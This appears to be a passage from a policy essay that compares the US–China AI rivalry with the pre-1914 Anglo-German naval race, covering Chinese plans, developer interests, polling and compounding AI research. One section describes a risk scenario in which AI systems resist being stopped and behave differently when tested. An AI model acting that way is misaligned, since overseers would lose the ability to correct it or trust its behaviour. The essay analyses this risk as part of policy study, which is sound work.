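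The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Its leaders take AI very seriously but want it used in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Chan expects China to innovate faster than America in robots and self-driving vehicles, because it has the world's largest manufacturing industry and most of the suppliers.

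Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Liu notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state program to build AGI would require.

These documents may not reveal a government's real aims. The German navy office's 1900 memorandum did not name Britain, although Tirpitz had privately called it the main enemy three years earlier. A government that secretly hoped to build AGI first might likewise leave that goal out of its public plans. But spending is harder to hide, and China's spending is consistent with the documents, so concealment is probably not the only reason Chinese plans omit AGI.

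China might also have chosen adoption because American controls left it too few chips for anything else, which supporters of the controls could count as a success. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for Chinese developers to rely entirely on scale when they have fewer chips and less money. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, finds that the AI+ Initiative closely follows the Communist Party's vision of AI from six years earlier. That vision predates the 2022 controls, so they cannot be the only reason for China's choice.

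The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. Edelman dislikes the idea of a race but thinks it is more deeply embedded in China than in America, where politicians use it mainly for effect. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cautiously conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

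By Crowe's reasoning in 1907, this is little comfort, because a country with the means can change its aims. His argument is strong here too, since AI that runs factories needs many of the same chips and engineers as a program to build AGI. But Rendall and colleagues fear that America could provoke the race it expects. They say the possibility of one country gaining a decisive advantage creates an intense security dilemma, whether or not anyone has started to pursue that advantage.

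### What AI developers believe

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, important members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. Several of the officials behind the chip controls had worked at a Washington research centre that Open Philanthropy funded because it worried about global catastrophes. The foundation had links to Anthropic and had given OpenAI $30 million, but it had no chips or models to sell. Its influence therefore fits the institutional reading better than a simple profit motive.

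Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should develop AI quickly together, keep advanced chips from their rivals, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democratic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued the same year that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He then launched a hedge fund, which by 2026 managed over $1.5 billion and invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

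If the first AGI decides the future, a country needs whoever can build it, which makes AI developers important much as Mahan's theory made naval officers important. As with Tirpitz, it is hard to tell how much AI developers believe arguments that serve their interests, although their call for a slowdown suggests that some of them take their own warnings seriously.

Trump's advisers have supported a race without sharing these beliefs. Sriram Krishnan, one of the White House's AI advisers, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". For Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American technology instead of China's. Unlike Tirpitz, who kept his battleship program when the enemy changed from France and Russia to Britain, American governments have moved from withholding chips to selling them while still treating China as the rival. This suggests that Washington is more committed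 to the rivalry than to any theory of how to win it.

Government departments had their own interests as well. According to Kahn, the Commerce Department wanted to keep its leading role in testing AI models, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that role. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the rules cover, and the Commerce Department gives advice. But this contest was about who would test the models, and it does not explain why the country was building them.

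### Public opinion and social imperialism

If American leaders hope that AI will win people over and put off reform, as in Wehler's theory of social imperialism, the strategy is not working well. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly.

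Trump's supporters are divided. In May more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. A poll that month by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models first. The institute has an interest in that result, but the AP-NORC poll is consistent with it.

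On 3 November voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents had practical local complaints about electricity bills, water use and pollution, and many of them may still want America to stay ahead of China. The AP-NORC figures are ambiguous in the same way, because a person can think AI is moving too fast and also fear that China would not slow down.

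A policy can prove unpopular even if its backers hoped it would win support. The German fleet, for example, did not stop the Social Democrats from winning the 1912 election. Wehler's theory fits the American case badly for a different reason. Tirpitz hoped the fleet would relieve existing discontent, whereas AI has itself become a source of discontent in America, and its supporters use the Chinese threat to overcome it. When the Meta-funded American Edge Project defended data centres, its head blamed a Chinese propaganda campaign for turning Americans against the centres.

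This resembles the campaign for the German navy bills more than it resembles social imperialism, since Tirpitz also used foreign dangers to persuade a doubtful public to support a program. But no popular movement like the Navy League is demanding more data centres.

### When people profit from a warning

This evidence about money and influence cannot settle whether China is a threat. A report can be true even if the person making it stands to profit, as Dawson's 1909 report from the Danzig shipyard was. A true report can also lead to a false conclusion, as happened at the Admiralty that year.

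Some of the claims in American warnings about China are much better supported than others. Chinese companies do build very capable AI. Edelman says American firms use Chinese models, despite misgivings, because they can cost 5 per cent as much as American ones. The danger to security is also real. Chan thinks it would be bad for the United States if China had a model like Mythos first and could test it on American defences. He rejects the idea of an AI race, so he has no need to exaggerate the danger to support it.

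There is much less evidence that China is racing to build AGI and that whoever gets there first will dominate the world. Someone can also accept both claims without opposing safety rules. SB 1047 would have required tests, and the May order would have made them voluntary. To show that such measures would let China win, opponents would have to estimate how long the measures would delay American companies and compare that delay with the American lead. A voluntary 90-day period might matter if the lead is three months, but it would hardly matter if the lead is 18 months.

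Critics of the idea of a race can have interests too, including foundations and campaigners whose work depends on public concern about AI. Their arguments need the same checking.

Talk of a race can also affect China's behaviour. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan in 2025. In the plan's opening, the White House declares that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it is consistent with Edelman's suspicion that American restrictions strengthened the nationalists in Beijing.

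## Where the comparison between battleships and AI fails

### Companies and customers pay for AI

A battleship cost money for as long as it was in service and earned none. The German navy office paid for its ships with taxes and loans.

American AI companies fund their models with investors' money and sales. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites an estimate that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024. The largest American owners of data centres were spending several times that amount in 2025. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing that year was about $140 billion.

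Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, also grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The companies spend some of this money on more computing power to build better models, which attract more customers. In Richardson's equation, the cost of the existing fleet slows its growth. With AI, that term can change sign, because revenue from existing models helps pay for the next ones.

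Neither the domestic nor the strategic reading of the naval race includes competition for private customers. Kehr's industrialists needed the landowners' votes because the state was the only buyer of German battleships. AI companies can keep building without a majority in Congress, as long as Congress does not stop them. Lobbying and coalitions therefore explain what the American government permits better than how much the companies build. The strategic reading is also incomplete, because American companies would still compete for customers if China stopped developing AI.

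Private funding is also less secure than funding under a Navy Law. Investors who lose confidence can withdraw within months, whereas Tirpitz's building schedule continued despite a tax revolt.

### Nobody can count AI capability

In 1909 the British argued about how many dreadnoughts Germany would have in 1912, and the argument ended in 1912, when anyone could count the ships. Arguments about AI are much harder to settle.

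Gregory Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that a test can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Unlike degrees Celsius, test scores do not have equal steps, so a small rise in a score may mean a small improvement or an enormous one. In 1909 the Admiralty could aim for 60 per cent more capital ships than Germany, but a government could not aim for 60 per cent more AI capability than a rival, and two governments could not write such a ratio into a treaty.

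Good tests are also becoming expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours. That could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Secrecy adds to the difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falling to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models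 could argue that the underlying pace had not changed, but Anthropic's unreleased models make that much harder to argue.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Tirpitz refused to let British attachés into German shipyards for much the same reason.

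A government that cannot see its rival's best model has an honest reason to fear the worst, as the Admiralty did when it watched Krupp's works grow. The same uncertainty also helps anyone who wants to raise an alarm. James Lewis, who writes on technology policy for CEPA, a research institute in Washington, complains that there are so many statistics about AI that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's September warning seriously but does not accept it as a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

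When a rival's progress in AI is poorly measured, it is harder to tell whether people who raise the alarm are honestly afraid, which would support the strategic reading, or find the alarm politically useful, which would support the domestic one. A mistaken forecast about AI may also never be exposed as clearly as the one in the naval race, which was eventually shown to be wrong once the ships could be counted.

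Computing power is easier to count than capability. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce, and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. The second measure matters because a country with many privately owned data centres might not be able to use them quickly in a crisis.

### The whole economy uses AI

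A battle fleet in the North Sea had few uses except to fight or threaten another fleet. AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon, as Horowitz (2018) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. A country that builds data centres is therefore not necessarily arming.

The analogy with Snyder's logrolling is weaker for AI because many people outside the industry gain from it, for example through better software or medical research. In the example of the fleet and the tariff, everyone outside the bargain paid for two policies and gained from neither. A government can have good reasons to support AI without any exchange of favours. Some people outside the industry will still lose, such as workers whose jobs disappear or neighbours of a noisy data centre, but not everyone will.

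AI's general use has two opposite effects on the strategic reading. Growth in a rival's AI industry is weaker evidence of hostile plans than new battleships were, but a rival can also turn civilian progress to military use without announcing an arms program. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with missile submarines, which deter a nuclear attack because an enemy cannot find them. They imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the science would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century, while the United States would still be bringing its planned new submarines into service.

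Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science, and the example is not a forecast. It describes a security dilemma in which a government could have reason to fear another country's research industry even if nobody there intended to threaten it. Limiting the danger by treaty would also be hard to do without giving up some of the civilian benefits. Churchill's naval holiday would have deprived shipyards of orders, but a comparable pause in AI would affect hospitals and software firms as well.

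### A leading model is soon out of date

The German law of 1908 set a battleship's service life at 20 years, but AI models fall behind far sooner. Späth (2026) finds in *The Great AI Game* that models anyone can download have regularly caught up with the leading ones within months. METR has measured AI progress by the time human experts need for the tasks that models can complete. In its original data, this time doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would double nine times in the three years a German yard needed to build a dreadnought.

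Tirpitz's permanent building rate made sense only if people knew roughly what they would be replacing in 20 years. No legislature could sensibly fix the number and type of AI models that far ahead. Supporters of AI can instead lock in infrastructure such as data centres, power stations and chip factories, which take years to build and remain useful after any particular model is obsolete.

Fast replacement also gives governments less reason to panic about any single release. If the British cabinet had ordered too few ships in 1909, it could not have repaired the mistake before 1911 or 1912. A company that falls behind with one AI model can catch up with the next, provided it has the chips and engineers. Crowe's warning that a country can change its intentions within the life of a battleship applies better to chip factories than to models.

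### Could a breakthrough erase a lead?

Every leading AI model makes its predecessors obsolete, as critics feared the *Dreadnought* had done to Britain's older battleships. But the leading developer keeps its chips, engineers and customers, much as Britain kept its shipyards. A new AI model would match the feared effect of the *Dreadnought* only if it made those advantages worthless too.

A leader in AI can usually adopt a cheaper method and run it on more chips. The method would erase the lead only if extra chips then added very little. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model looked to some people like such a breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues think something similar is likely in the long run, when better methods may let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. This would weaken both export controls and the richest companies' advantage.

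Horowitz describes how a country can also lose its lead by failing to find the best use for a new technology. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted aircraft carriers mainly to provide spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Similarly, a country could have the best AI models and lose ground to one that finds better uses for AI.

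### Could AI research enlarge a lead?

AI that helps design better AI could have the opposite effect from the one Fisher's critics feared. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, tries to estimate how much help the researchers must be getting. She notes that models improve through both greater computing power and better methods. If only the methods speed up, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

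Finding methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra thinks research work may now need to speed up about tenfold. The calculation is rough, but Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at twelvefold.

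The effect this would have on a race depends on whether the follower gets the same help. Suppose one developer is six months ahead, and each developer's research pace doubles whenever its capability doubles. The table measures capability in months of progress at the old pace.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| After 6 months | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| After 12 months | 48 | 24 | 24 |
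| After 18 months | 96 | 48 | 48 |

The gap in capability doubles every six months, but the follower stays six months behind the leader. A compounding lead therefore matters most if the leader can do something decisive in those six months, such as disable the follower's computers. Otherwise, the follower eventually gets the same capability.

However, the follower may have fewer resources. Under Cotra's formula, a developer with equally good AI researchers but a quarter of the computing power for experiments would make discoveries half as fast. Its delay would then grow in calendar time as well, though copying the leader's models would shorten it.

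The evidence does not yet show that such compounding will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but much of what it measured involved tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Research that needs good judgement about what to try next could slow the process.

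Even the possibility of a sudden and decisive jump in AI could make the rivalry more dangerous. Pruet and colleagues distinguish such jumps from gradual progress. If AI improves gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose more from a war than from its rival's progress. If it expects a decisive jump, it may think it would lose less by attacking its rival's AI program than by waiting. The German fear of another Copenhagen followed a similar logic, although in that case the stronger navy was expected to strike first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that America or China would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity, but they do not rule it out in a crisis.

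### Both sides could lose control

People would still command the ships, whoever won the naval race. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race could end with neither government in control, because a superintelligent system might pursue its own aims and resist attempts to stop it. Developers train models by rewarding their behaviour, which does not reliably reveal why the models behave that way. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently. A system might harm people without hating them, by using resources they depend on.

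Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race could raise the danger by leaving less time and money for safety research and by encouraging secrecy, and the outcome for everyone might then depend on the least careful developer.

Neither America nor China gains from building an AI that it cannot control, which gives them a common interest that Britain and Germany lacked. In 1912 Britain and Germany could each hope to gain from a stronger fleet. But a shared danger does not guarantee restraint, because officials who think a rival's victory would be intolerable may accept a serious risk of losing control of an AI to prevent it.

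Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion, that America should race far enough ahead that it can later slow down and spend the time on safety. This could work if the lead were large and the government wanted to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait quietly or that the Trump administration would give safety such priority. Before 1909, Germany increased its naval program while Britain saved money by using up its lead, which is a small warning about this plan.

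A Krupp director had no reason to fear that a battleship would turn on its owners, but AI developers may be endangered by the systems they build. Their interests are therefore not simply those of an arms maker looking for orders.

### Is "arms race" the right term?

James Lewis would drop the phrase "arms race" altogether. He argues that AI is a software tool that is not easily made lethal, and that dozens of private companies are developing it for profit, so revenue and market share measure success better than a count of weapons. In his view, politicians talk about an arms race mostly to demand more spending or criticize their opponents. He points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

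*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. It finds broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses, but that it could include an arms race in military AI.

There is good evidence for such a contest within the wider one. Späth reports that in February 2026 the American military used a targeting system that included Anthropic's Claude to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In an earlier test of the system, 20 people worked as efficiently as a targeting unit of about 2,000 had in the 2003 Iraq war. These figures make Lewis's claim that AI is not easily made lethal look weak, though he is right that most AI companies mainly sell other things.

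The strategic reading is most useful for military AI. Governments pay for it, and an armed force that takes hours to choose a target has reason to worry about an enemy that takes minutes. Commercial demand explains more of the wider competition in AI. Calling the whole competition an arms race makes ordinary business look like preparation for war, but rejecting the term entirely could hide the military preparations that are taking place.

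### What still carries over

Financial depth helped Britain to win the naval race, and Bönker notes that clear-headed people in both countries saw almost at once how the contest would end. Financial depth still matters in AI, which favours those who can keep buying computing power. By James Lewis's figures, American companies invest almost three times as much in AI as Chinese ones.

Money probably buys a less secure lead in AI than it did at sea. Germany could learn from the *Dreadnought*'s design, but it still had to pay for all the steel in its own ships. An AI company that distils a rival's model can avoid some of the research costs that the rival paid. Observers also can't judge the likely winner as confidently as naval observers could, because nobody knows how much computing power a decisive advance would require, or whether one will come.

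The German quarrel over taxes is also a reason to watch who ends up paying for AI. Investors now pay for much of it in the hope of later profits. If those profits disappoint, the companies may ask governments for much more support, and the bargaining among domestic interests that Kehr described would matter more than it does today.
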